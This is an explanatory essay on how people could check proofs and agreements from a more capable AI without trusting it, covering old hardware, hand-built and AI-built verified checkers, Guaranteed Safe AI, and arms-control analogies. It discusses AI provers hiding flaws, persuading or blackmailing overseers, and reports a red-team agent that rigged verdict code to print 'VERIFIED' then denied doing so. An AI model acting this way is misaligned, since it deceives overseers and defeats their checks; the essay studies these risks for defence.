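Using an old processor is probably the best protection, just as using an old compiler is. A processor made in 2005 predates both Lean and the AI systems under suspicion. Arms-control researchers have suggested processors from the 1970s for a similar reason. Since 2003, ordinary PC processors have been able to run 64-bit programs, which can use more than four gigabytes of memory. If a 2005 machine were 50 times slower than Sutherland's, nanoda's 28-minute run would take about 23 hours, a reasonable wait for an important result. The machine's owners should keep it off the internet and refuse firmware updates, since an update can change how an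 old processor behaves.

They also need evidence that the machine matches its label. Huang dissolved the casings of a batch of memory cards, all labelled as the same Kingston product, and found many different chips inside.

Machines from different brands are not fully independent, because they share suppliers. Apple, AMD and Nvidia all have their most advanced chips made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, three companies sell most of the world's chip-design software, and a few others make most of the world's memory chips. A Trojan inserted through the design software could reach rival brands at once. Choosing machines of different ages, with chips from different designers and foundries, makes more sense than buying one from each brand. The checkers should differ too, because a correct processor does not fix the errors in a flawed checker.

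### How far a person can get with a pencil

People can also check a proof without any processor. For example, they can check a formal proof that A implies A, which uses the two axioms A → (B → A) and (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)).

| Step | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → ((A → A) → A) | First axiom, with A → A in place of B |
| 2 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Second axiom, with A → A in place of B and A in place of C |
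| 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | From steps 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A → (A → A) | First axiom, with A in place of B |
| 5 | A → A | From steps 3 and 4 |

It takes about a minute to compare each step with the rule, so a person working eight hours a day can check about 480 steps a day, or about 120,000 a year. A proof of a few thousand steps therefore takes a week or two of dull work, and several people can check it separately.

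The proofs of 2026 are far too long to check this way. At one line a minute, the 76,000-line version of the Riemann proof would take one person about 32 working weeks, and the original 17 million lines would take more than 140 years. Even these estimates are too low, because one line of Lean can stand for hundreds of steps like those in the table.

Checking a random sample doesn't solve the problem, since a false proof needs only one bad step. If a proof expands to a billion steps and 1,000 people each check 480 of them, they have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of checking the bad one. People also can't establish that a computer is trustworthy by working through short proofs and comparing its verdicts with their own, because a Trojan with a trigger would not activate on short proofs.

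## Could people build or audit a checker without help from AI?

People can check a few thousand steps by hand, but they need a program to check the proofs of 2026. If they suspect that the prover has influenced the available programs, they have to write their own or read an existing one closely enough to trust it.

### What it has cost people so far

People built every component of the trusted computing base before AI systems could write useful programs. The easiest to build is a verifier for Metamath, the system with essentially one rule. Raph Levien wrote one in Python, and the source file, *raph leviens mmverify metamath python proof checker* (Levien, 2019), carries his copyright notice from 2002. It is 360 lines long, according to the documentation of Eqthy, another small proof language. More than a dozen Metamath verifiers now exist, according to Metamath's home page.

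Building a verified compiler takes years. Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports that the back end of CompCert, the verified C compiler, took about 37,000 lines of Coq and two person-years. Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011) gives figures of 50,000 lines and four person-years.

The operating-system kernel seL4 took about 25 person-years to build and verify, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Heiser (2009), one of the project's leaders, attributed two weeks to the first version of the C code, two person-years to the design, ten to general tools for this kind of proof and twelve to the proof itself. He put the cost at about six million dollars and thought a second team could repeat the verification in six person-years. The proof has kept growing with the kernel, and *QED at Large*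 (2020), a survey of such projects, gives a later figure of 480,000 lines.

| Project | Size | Human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Levien's Metamath verifier | 360 lines of Python | one person |
| CompCert's back end, 2009 | 37,000 lines of Coq | 2 person-years |
| CompCert, 2011 | 50,000 lines of Coq | 4 person-years |
| seL4, 2009 | 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of proof | 25 person-years |

There is no count of the hours spent on Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, but there are dates. In 2011 the Dutch computer scientist Freek Wiedijk heard a talk on verifying the Lisp system that runs Milawa and asked whether the same could be done for HOL Light. CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists four preparatory papers between 2013 and 2020, and the system was finished in 2022. Six people in total wrote those papers and the one that announced Candle, presumably while doing other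 work.

A government or a large foundation could afford any of this, but it would have to wait, and the wait looks longer every month compared with the time the work takes with AI. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a verified compiler that one developer built from scratch in 34 days with Claude Code. He began with a language that had only integer variables and added features one at a time. The proofs took so long to run that the code was usually ahead of them, so the compiler was unverified for most of that time. Axon and CompCert probably differ a good deal in scope, so the two figures don't give a fair ratio, but a team that did everything by hand would still need years rather than weeks.

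### Reading the checker and reading the proof

An audit takes much less time than a rewrite. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM in the 1970s, reported rates of roughly 100 to 150 lines an hour. The table uses the top of that range.

| Text | Lines | Hours for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| Levien's Metamath verifier | 360 | 2.4 |
| A Lean checker with the modules it uses | 5,000 | 33 |
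| The trusted lines of DeepMind's Signal proof | 26,000 | 173 |
| The shortest Riemann proof | 76,000 | 507 |
| The original Riemann proof | 17 million | 113,000 |

One person can read a Lean checker in a working week, so having twenty people each read all of it would take less than half a person-year in total. Reading the original Riemann proof would take one person about 57 years of full-time work.

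People can read the checker, but in practice they can't verify the proof by reading it. A thousand readers could split the proof and finish in about three weeks, but each line would have only one reader. If the person who got a bad step had an even chance of noticing it, the review would miss the error half the time.

The rate comes from inspectors looking for ordinary mistakes in ordinary programs. A proof kernel is dense, and a reader who suspects a deliberate flaw has to consider what else each line could do. Tripling the estimate for the Lean checker gives 100 hours, which is still manageable. How much a reader would find in those hours matters more than the number of hours.

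### What readers miss

Testing found 16 bugs in the seL4 operating system kernel before the proof of its correctness was under way. According to Heiser, the proof then found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Most of the errors in the C code were simple, such as typing mistakes and misread specifications. Skilled people had written that code from a precise design, and they made roughly one mistake for every 50 lines. At that rate, a new 5,000-line checker would start with about 100 mistakes, though an operating system is harder to write.

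A more direct example is a checker of almost exactly that size. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its kernel after checking that they are safe. Its own analysis is cautious and rejects some safe programs, so a research project called BCF lets users attach a proof of safety, which a proof checker inside the kernel examines. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports 13 bugs in that proof checker, which has about 5,000 lines of C. The checker also accepted some kinds of proof step without examining them, and these made up 7.2 per cent of the steps in the proofs from BCF's own evaluation.

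One of the bugs was in a rule that looks correct. It let a proof replace a comparison of two products, y × a < x × a, with a comparison of y and x that takes the sign of a into account. This is valid for ordinary whole numbers, but a signed 8-bit number in a processor only runs from −128 to 127, so 64 × 2 wraps round to −128. With y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the first comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, while the second becomes 64 < 0, which is false. The rule needed a condition that the numbers have enough bits to hold the products. The Rutgers researchers found the bug because their own proof of the rule failed. They used this one false equation to build a 13-step certificate that would get any program accepted as safe, and a Linux kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forged certificates.

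As far as anyone knows, nobody planted that mistake, and planted ones are harder to see. Between 2005 and 2015 the Underhanded C Contest invited programmers to write C code that looks harmless but is designed to do something wrong. The 2015 task, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was to write a program for a disarmament treaty. The program compares an object's radiation with that of a real warhead and reports whether they match, and entrants had to make it accept a fake. The winner, Linus Åkesson, defined a number format in one file under a name that C's standard mathematics library uses for a format of another size. A function in a second file used the library's format, so it read 64-bit measurements as 32-bit numbers, although each file looks correct when read separately.

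Adding readers helps much less with disguised flaws than with ordinary mistakes. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each reader has a 50 per cent chance of spotting an ordinary mistake. Ten readers working separately will all miss it about once in a thousand times. If a flaw is so well disguised that each reader has only a 2 per cent chance of spotting it, ten will all miss it 82 per cent of the time, and a hundred will all miss it 13 per cent of the time. Flaws can presumably be disguised better than the best human contestants have managed. The record outside contests isn't encouraging either. Lean's kernel had many expert readers before the summer of 2026, and the XZ backdoor sat for about a month in release archives that anyone could open.

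### Fewer people write code

Even if a group of programmers built a checker with no AI help, the current editor, compiler and operating system on their machines would probably contain AI-written code. In 2026 Google and Anthropic both reported that AI writes most of their new code, though these are the companies' own figures and they may not count the same way. AI probably also helped design the group's hardware, since Synopsys and Cadence, the two largest sellers of chip-design software, both offer tools that use machine learning to arrange circuits.

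The group also needs people who can do the work. In the Keel project the researchers chose the goals, the design and the theorems, while Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon helped to write the proofs and the program. That is a sensible way to get a result, but it gives nobody practice in writing a large proof by hand, and people who don't practise a skill tend to lose it. Plenty of programmers who wrote kernels and verified compilers without AI are still working, but in twenty years an institution might have to train such people specially.

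### Freezing the tools

One option is to use only software and machines made before AI could have influenced them. GitHub released Copilot, the first widely used AI programming assistant, in 2021, so 2020 is a reasonable cut-off. Mature versions of Metamath, HOL Light, Isabelle and Coq existed by then, as did the compilers and processors needed to run them.

The Riemann proof is written in Lean 4, whose first official version came out in 2023, so no older, frozen checker can read it as it stands. Someone would have to translate it into an older system. An AI could do that, as long as people read the translated statement and its definitions.

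Frozen software also keeps its bugs. A 2014 copy of Isabelle accepts circular definitions that lead to a contradiction, and an old copy of GMP still has its arithmetic bugs. People can work around a known bug, for example with a short program that rejects any file containing the kind of definition that triggers it. They can also repair the old source by hand and compile it with the old compiler, because a freeze that excludes new authors can still allow changes.

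The main drawback of freezing a checker is the bugs that people don't know about, because the prover can study the old program indefinitely and the program will never change. A freeze therefore protects well against tampering but not against flaws that were there from the start. It makes most sense for programs so short that few such flaws can remain.

### A logic simple enough to start again

One argument for a small, simple logic is that people could more easily build or audit its checker without AI. Mario Carneiro designed Metamath Zero to keep its verifier as simple as possible and to make it easy for a person to see what a proven theorem means. The second aim matters as much as the first because someone still has to read the theorem's statement.

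Ordinary Metamath is weaker on that point. According to nLab, an online reference work, the separate program that looks for harmful definitions follows more complicated rules than the verifier, which has a single rule of substitution. An auditor who reads only the verifier's 360 lines therefore skips the harder part of the audit.

Because the verifier is so short, people could require the prover to hand over the finished proof before they write the verifier. The proof then couldn't contain a trick aimed at a particular bug in it. The prover could still guess the mistakes programmers usually make, because different programmers can make the same ones, as the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Several people should therefore write verifiers separately and test them on files known to be invalid. They should also strictly limit second attempts, because a prover that sees which verifiers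 rejected its file, and why, learns something about them.

Writing new checkers without AI might delay the answer by a week or two if they used Metamath's rules. It would take far longer with Lean's rules, because each checker would need thousands of lines of code.

### Borrowing the AI's labour

People can also let the AI system build the checker without having to trust the system. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program accepts only valid proofs, and an older checker examines that proof. In Davis's Milawa project, people did this work and used each version of the checker to verify the next. Two projects published in November 2026 used AI agents to do it.

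Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, worked on checkers for automatic solvers. A solver takes a formula and looks for values that make it true. If it finds some, anyone can try them out. If it reports that there are none, people have to believe it or ask for a certificate, which is a proof in very small steps. For example, take four conditions on two variables that can each be true or false:

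1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If x is false, condition 1 makes y true and condition 2 makes y false, so x has to be true. But then condition 3 makes y true and condition 4 makes y false, so no values satisfy all four conditions. A certificate lists these deductions and the conditions each one uses, so the program that checks it can be short.

AI agents, nearly all running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote everything in Philipp's project, including 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust. No person read the proofs or the programs. People only decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, which are 2,546 lines of Isabelle and another 2,538 lines that restate them for the Rust programs. Reading the specifications at 150 lines an hour would take 34 hours, about the same as for a Lean checker.

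The trusted computing base also included some unproved code, such as the programs that read the input files and print the verdict, and the tools that stop agents from changing the specifications. Philipp counts about 9,800 lines of this code, and no person read those either. Reading them would have taken about 65 hours, which seems worthwhile. The agents tested the code instead, mostly by comparing two separately written versions. When reviewers deliberately made 18 changes to one of these programs, the agents' original tests missed 15, three of which could have led to a false verdict.

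Philipp ran a set of attacks on the finished checkers and the tools around them. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but the tools had six gaps. For instance, an agent couldn't alter a protected specification with its editing tool but could do so with an ordinary shell command. One agent, instructed to act as an attacker, changed the unproved code that prints the verdict so that a hidden setting made it print "s VERIFIED" for a rejected proof, then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed the six gaps, but the protections still run under the same user account as the agents they are meant to restrict.

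The checkers also exposed defects in tools that people already relied on. Three established proof checkers accepted "proofs" that satisfiable formulas have no solution. One of them, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a formula makes variable 8 true and variable 10 false, but writes the 10 as 010, drat-trim reads variable 8 as both true and false and accepts a one-line proof of contradiction. Four solvers, including Microsoft's widely used z3, reported that some solvable problems had no solution. Philipp told the maintainers of five tools on 18 November, and within three days the developers of clasp, another of the four solvers, had fixed both of its reported defects.

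Keel, the verified replacement for BCF's checker, follows a similar plan. The AI tools helped write a mathematical version of the checker in Lean, a C version, and proofs that the C version does what the mathematical one does and never misuses memory. The proof connecting the two versions is 52,398 lines long by itself. Cai and colleagues compared Keel with the old checker on 64 million altered certificates and found no crashes or memory leaks. Keel is also about 1.3 times faster than the old checker inside the Linux kernel.

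They still trust the part of Linux that formulates what has to be proved, their definitions of binary arithmetic and of C, their description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the C compiler, and a program that prints the verified code as C text. The AI tools also helped write the printing program, which is unverified. One wrong character in its output can matter, so a suspicious user should probably read the printed C as well.

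### Where this goes round in a circle

Philipp's faster checkers are written in Rust, and a program called Verus verified them. Verus translates what must be proved into formulas and uses z3 to determine whether they have solutions, but it doesn't produce a proof itself. The first version of the argument was therefore circular, because it relied on z3 to show that the checkers were trustworthy, and the checkers were meant to catch z3's errors.

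Isabelle breaks this circle because its kernel doesn't rely on z3. For each type of certificate, the agents also wrote a slower checker in Isabelle and proved it sound there. Philipp then made z3 supply a certificate for each of the 3,726 answers it had given while Verus verified the three Rust checkers and 17 example programs. The Rust and Isabelle checkers both accepted 3,710 of these certificates, and a separate chain built in Isabelle handled the other 16. If z3 had wrongly approved a Rust checker, the Isabelle checker should have rejected the certificate.

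The review was also partly circular, because the agents who reviewed the specifications were mostly the same model as the agents who wrote them. Philipp acknowledges that their errors aren't independent. Reviews by separate agents did find real problems. One component failed four of its six reviews, even though its own checks had reported full success every time. But another copy of the model is likely to share any blind spot or reason to leave something out, so it is a poor check on either.

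Isabelle's age is also weak assurance that AI hasn't influenced it. Isabelle dates back to the 1980s, but Philipp used the 2025-2 release on a current laptop, and his threat model excludes attacks on the hardware and the operating system. Keel's checker is Lean, in which AI systems had found soundness bugs a few months earlier. As with the Lean port of CompCert, one bug that a prover had found but not reported would be enough to get a sabotaged program approved.

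People can break the circle fully only if it begins with something that no capable AI has influenced. Put together, the available pieces suggest an order:

1. People write a verifier for a very simple logic, or take one from before 2021, and run it on an old machine with an old compiler or one built up from hex0.
2. The AI system writes a fast checker for a richer logic and proves, in the simple logic, that the checker's machine code accepts only valid proofs.
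3. People read the statement of that theorem and the definitions in it, including the description of the processor.
4. The old verifier checks the proof, and people use the fast checker from then on.

Nobody has done all of this. CakeML and Candle come closest, although HOL4, which checked their proofs, is much more complicated than a Metamath verifier. The fourth step is the weakest, because a flaw in the old verifier would let a bad checker be accepted permanently. It makes sense to check that step most carefully, using several verifiers that people wrote separately after the AI system had handed over its proof.

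### Choosing the statement

Even a verified checker can accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. This can happen with Sundance, a new solver that produces proofs. Its input may add a condition and then withdraw it, but Sundance ignores the withdrawal. If the input sets x to 1, withdraws that, and then sets x to 2, Sundance reports that there is no solution and proves it from x = 1 and x = 2. Philipp's verified checker accepts the proof because those two conditions contradict each other. The remedy is for the checker to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the solver's version.

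A program can apply that remedy once somebody has thought of it, but it can't decide what people mean. While writing their specifications, Philipp's agents found that the published standard for solver inputs defines one operation with a misplaced bracket, so the definition can't be read as a formula. Elsewhere, the standard's literal wording gave different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents followed what they took to be the intended meaning. They were probably right, but a person has to confirm choices like this, since a proof can't establish what was intended.

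AI can still help people judge whether a specification matches their intentions. It can derive more familiar consequences from the specification and have the old checker confirm them, so that people can compare those with what they intended. A mistake in a definition of prime numbers is easy to overlook, but it becomes obvious when someone proves from the definition that 9 is prime. This help is safe as long as people choose which consequences to ask for, because an AI system could choose only those that look right and leave an error hidden.

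The hardest omissions to notice in a specification are properties that nobody thought to require. Philipp's main specification requires that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the formula has no solution. It doesn't require the checker to accept valid certificates. A checker that secretly rejects every valid certificate containing a certain mark would meet this specification, and so would one that copies its input to a hidden channel. To rule out the first flaw, Philipp suggests adding a theorem that the checker accepts every valid certificate. An AI system could probably prove it within days, but a person first has to notice that it is missing.

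## What trust would remain in an agreement that rests on proofs?

Some AI researchers want to use proof checkers to protect people from superintelligent machines. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made the boldest such proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They expect AI systems that can out-argue and out-hack their overseers. They want safety to rest on mathematical proof because even a superintelligence can't prove a falsehood.

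Tegmark and Omohundro build on proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a stated requirement, and the computer checks the proof before running it. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware to enforce this everywhere that matters. Graphics processors would not run a program without a valid proof, and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety. The hardware would also enforce rules for changing the rules, such as a voting procedure. AI systems may write the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker", which people can write in a few hundred lines. People then have to understand only the checker and the requirements.

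Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proofs can work. By Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorem), any statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a powerful enough adversary may find. But a safe machine may have no proof short enough to write down. One could in principle prove a property of a finite computer by checking all its states, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, about 10²⁴⁶⁶. For a machine that acts in the world, a missing proof may also mean that the axioms describe the world too loosely. An agreement that treated "not proved" as "violated" would punish some honest behaviour.

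Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of harm. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, where the proof is short enough for people to read. They consider level 9 sufficient for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. They hope such proofs will help parties who don't trust each other make agreements, as inspections did for nuclear treaties.

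### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson replied to both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Three of his five objections concern the world model. He argues that a proof is about symbols and that the world is not a symbol system. For example, engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of it.

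He also thinks the threats that matter most are too complicated to model and that nobody could collect the data needed to start such a model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, one would have to simulate years in the life of a human body, which has 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. His fourth objection is that AI systems able to fill these gaps would be so powerful that their help would come too late.

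The fifth applies even if the other four fail. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a correct proof that it can't make anything dangerous. Dickson asks, "how do we know that the machine described by the proof is this machine"? Its wiring might differ from the wiring in the proof. Someone talking to a chatbot over the internet has even less chance of finding out whether the proof describes the system they are using. Dickson concludes that such proofs are useful only with continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

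A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a grander claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make, since they want DNA synthesisers that can't produce certain known pathogens. Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, gave a fuller answer in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She writes that a model can be reliable without being exact if it errs on the side of caution. It doesn't have to predict a temperature if it can guarantee that the temperature stays below 50. One could show that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and establishing that none lets it in. This cautious test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

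A commenter on Ammann's post called the claim that cautious models of this kind are feasible and informative "risible". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

DeepMind's four-week proof about Signal's library in 2026 suggests that proofs about software have become much easier to get. Progress on world models has been slower. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents formally checkable world models as a vision, though it cites early results in which researchers could measure a learned model's error. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works and warns that accurate prediction doesn't make a model safe to act on, because an error in its observations or memory can lead to a dangerous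 decision and survive later updates. An agreement could therefore rely much more safely on a proof about a program than on a proof about the world.

Ammann also limits her claim to AI systems that are too dangerous for today's safety methods but can't yet discover and exploit new physics. A mind beyond that limit could use effects that the world model leaves out. Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), likewise said that proofs of safety in general might lose their relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

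On Dickson's fifth objection, Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a proof to a particular system. She agrees that people would also need hardware they can trust, a problem arms-control researchers have been working on for more than thirty years.

### The green light

Past treaties between the United States and Russia required each side to destroy missiles and aircraft, which the other could see. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*, the Americans cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left them in the Arizona desert for the Russians to observe. Nobody can verify the destruction of a warhead that way, because its design is secret. Inspectors would learn too much by looking inside, but without looking they can't tell whether the warhead is a fake.

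A warhead gives off radiation that could identify it, but the full measurement would also reveal how the warhead is built. Since the early 1990s, researchers have therefore tried to make information barriers, devices that take the measurement, keep the data inside and show only a pass or a fail. The host country has to be sure that the device leaks nothing, while the inspector has to be sure that the result reflects a real measurement and that the host can't force a pass with a hidden switch.

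Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s saw such a light, and one remarked that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to an account on the Lifeboat Foundation's website. Alexander Glaser of Princeton University, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), agrees that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can turn the light green at will.

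One remedy is for the two sides to design the device together, as Britain and Norway did in a project that began in 2007. They published the circuit diagrams and software. But the device the host supplies may not follow the shared design, so the inspector can also choose equipment at random. Suppose the host supplies 20 supposedly identical devices. The inspector picks one to measure the warhead and takes the other 19 home to dismantle. The one used stays behind because it has held secret information. If the host rigged one device, the inspector has a 1 in 20 chance of using it and otherwise takes it home. If the host rigged two or more, the inspector takes home at least one. The method works only if the inspector can recognise a rigged device after taking it apart.

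Moritz Kütt and Glaser describe another approach in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019). By their account, no earlier inspection device had satisfied both sides, and they blamed the electronics. One device ran Windows XP, and their own first prototype ran Linux on a modern processor whose design is proprietary. So they built their second prototype around an Apple IIe, a home computer. Its processor, the 6502, was designed in the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, while modern processors have billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its whole circuit and rebuilt it from separate transistors. Its designers could hardly have planted a flaw to subvert these warhead inspections, because nobody had yet planned the inspections or written the software for them.

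The device compares each item with a template, a measurement of an item that both sides accept as genuine, such as a warhead that inspectors saw someone remove from a randomly chosen missile. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, sorts them by energy and groups them into 12 ranges. If Mᵢ is the count for the item in range i and Tᵢ the count in the template, the program calculates

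χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

and passes the item if the result is below an agreed limit. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium added as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the scores never came close to overlapping. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device only on small laboratory sources, never on a warhead. The two add-on cards that connect the detector are new designs, so they lack the protection of age, though their diagrams are public. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector needs evidence that a given chip is old. They suggest examining the chip with X-rays or tracing where it came from.

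### What works against a stronger party

Checking a mathematical proof is easier than inspecting a warhead, because nothing about the proof has to be secret. Both sides can publish the checker and the proof, and anyone can run the checker on the proof. But the agreement has the same problem as a warhead inspection if it also covers a physical fact, such as whether a data centre runs the program described in the proof. An AI system that owns the data centre, built its sensors and controls access to it is in the same position as Glaser's host.

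In arms control, a pass or fail light keeps secrets from the inspector. When people check a proof from a more capable mind, the light limits that mind's influence on them. A proof of 17 million lines has room for an argument designed to mislead its readers, but people who see only the verdict receive a single bit. Ammann applies the same idea to designs that an AI system proposes. If the system must also prove that its design is the only one that meets the specification, it can choose only whether to hand the design over. Few real designs are unique, so she would also accept a limit on how much choice the system has.

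Relying on old equipment is the arms-control method that holds up best, because it depends much more on a machine's age than on who is cleverer. The 6502 can address only 64 kilobytes of memory, which is too little for the proofs of 2026. It is also very roughly 100,000 times slower than a modern processor, so nanoda's 28-minute check of the Riemann proof would take more than five years even if it fitted in memory. A processor from 2005 is a better compromise between age and speed.

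Joint design fares worst. American and Russian engineers can follow each other's suggestions, and each side has experts who know the usual tricks. People working with a superintelligence couldn't tell which of its helpful suggestions would matter later, so they would have to design the checker alone and let it comment only after they had finished, if at all.

Random selection still helps if the choice is really random, which people can arrange by throwing dice in public. But taking apart 19 devices is useless if people don't recognise the tampering when they see it. Altered dopants can already escape an ordinary microscope inspection, and a more capable designer could presumably hide tampering better.

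Nuclear treaties also rely on each side being able to respond if the other cheats, and this kind of agreement may lack that protection. If Russia had caught the United States cheating, it could have left the treaty and built more weapons. A weaker party that discovers a forged proof may no longer be able to do anything about it.

### What people would still have to believe

Each row of the table adds to the chance that some layer is flawed, and more coin tosses or longer proofs don't reduce it.

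| What people must believe | Best support available | Who could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | A century of set theory without a known contradiction; the logic can't prove its own consistency | Nobody can tamper with it, but a stronger mind could find a contradiction first |
| The specification means what people intend | Many readers, who also examine familiar consequences of it | Anyone who helps to draft it, including an AI assistant |
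| The checker follows the rules | A few hundred lines that many people have read, or a soundness proof | Its authors, or a prover who finds an honest mistake |
| The executable matches the source | A build that starts from 357 bytes, a second compiler from before the AI existed, or a proof about the machine code | Authors of compilers, operating systems and other build tools |
| The hardware follows its manual | Old machines from several makers that give the same verdict | Chip designers, foundries, and anyone with access to the machines |
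| Nobody has swapped any of these since | Many copies with separate owners | Custodians, burglars and repairers |
| People report the verdict honestly and act on it | Many witnesses who run the check themselves | Anyone who can bribe, threaten or persuade them |

People can greatly reduce the trust they must place in the checker, the executable and the hardware by using several of each and choosing small, old ones. The specification is a harder problem, and how hard depends on what the agreement promises. A statement such as "this program never opens a file without the right password" involves only the program and its inputs. A promise never to harm people requires a definition of harm and a model of everything that might cause it. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge this and would begin with computer security and other requirements that are easy to state. An agreement limited to such requirements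 would leave much more to ordinary trust, but people would know what they had been promised.

Keeping the official copy of the checker safe gets harder with time. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone replaces it unnoticed. Over 50 years, the chance of a replacement is almost 40 per cent. If three separate custodians each hold a copy and never compare them, the chance that all three copies are replaced is about 6 per cent. If they compare copies every year, an attacker has to replace all three in the same year to go unnoticed, and the chance over 50 years falls to about 0.005 per cent. These figures are invented and assume that the custodians fail independently, but they show how much regular comparison can reduce the risk.

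Custodians usually compare files by their fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file with a standard formula. A far more capable mind might find a way to make two different files with the same fingerprint, so comparing the files themselves is safer. This is easy for a 360-line program, which people could print in a book and keep in thousands of libraries. Machines are harder to preserve because they wear out, and the more capable mind could have shaped any newly made spare parts.

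The people who read the verdict are probably the weakest part of such an agreement. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI systems to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and they consider it risky to give a small group too much power. They would therefore let secure hardware act on the verdict without human approval. That protects against a corrupt official, but the agreement then depends on the hardware and on the people who can change its rules. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a reliably cautious model of human psychology, and nobody has shown how. The best protection available is for thousands of people to repeat the check at home, so that an official would gain nothing by falsifying the verdict.

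A proof checker doesn't help if it rejects a proof and people accept the claim anyway, perhaps because the AI system has a good explanation and the benefits are large. Someone would have to decide in advance what happens after a rejection.

### Terms for an agreement

The most important term of the agreement is that the weaker party chooses the checker and fixes it before the stronger party can influence it. In practice, people would have to freeze a program from before 2021 or write one without AI help. They would give up speed and convenience, and a patient prover could still find and exploit any undiscovered flaws.

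Even if the checker is fixed, people need some way to repair flaws they find in it. One safe rule is that they may add checkers but never remove any, and a proof counts only if every checker accepts it. A new checker can then only cause more proofs to be rejected, so it can't let through a false proof that the old ones would have stopped, no matter who wrote the new checker. The rule fails if someone adds a checker that rejects nearly everything, so the agreement must also include a way to challenge a rejection.

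A second term would require proofs in a simple logic like Metamath's. The stronger party would do most of the extra work, because it would have to write longer proofs. People would need more storage and computer time, and they would have to read more definitions, since a simple logic builds in fewer concepts. The weaker party should fix the important definitions itself and allow new ones only as abbreviations. If the proofs become too long, the two sides could switch to a faster checker that the old verifier has approved, though a mistaken approval would affect every later verdict.

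Under a third term, both sides would keep every proof and recheck them all whenever anyone finds a flaw. Rechecking takes little computing. At 28 minutes each, 10,000 proofs as long as the original Riemann proof would take one computer 194 days, or a hundred computers about two days. But a proof that fails the second check may still have a true conclusion, so the stronger party should get a fixed time to supply a new proof. The agreement also has to say which permissions lapse in the meantime. If all of them lapse at once, either side could save up a flaw and reveal it when a suspension suits it, but if none do, a forger gains time. Rechecking also doesn't protect against a flaw that only the forger knows.

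The fourth term is that nothing irreversible should depend on one verdict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest permissions that expire, so that an AI system must stop or switch to a safe mode unless it passes a new verification. They also want a trustworthy backup that can take over, because people can't safely turn off the controller of a moving car. In a similar proposal from Tegmark and Omohundro, AI hardware needs a steady supply of digital tokens, and whoever issues the tokens can stop the hardware by withholding them.

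Waiting before any irreversible step also helps. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find half of the remaining flaws in a checker every six months. After two years they will have found about 94 per cent of them, so a two-year delay would expose most forgeries, as long as people recheck the old proofs. But people would lose two years of the step's benefits, which could be large if the step is releasing a cure for a disease. Researchers may also never find the flaws that only a far stronger mind can see.

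Reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible one. A country could let an AI system run its electricity grid under a permission that expires every month. After ten years, nobody may remember how to run the grid without it, and the monthly renewal becomes a formality. To remain able to end the permission, the country would have to keep training and paying people who could take over, and sometimes let them run the grid. Governments tend to cut such spending when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

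### What the stronger party needs

A more capable system needs an agreement with people only while they can offer or withhold something it can't take, such as electricity, hardware or legal rights. It will then also want to know that it will get what it was promised when it supplies a valid proof.

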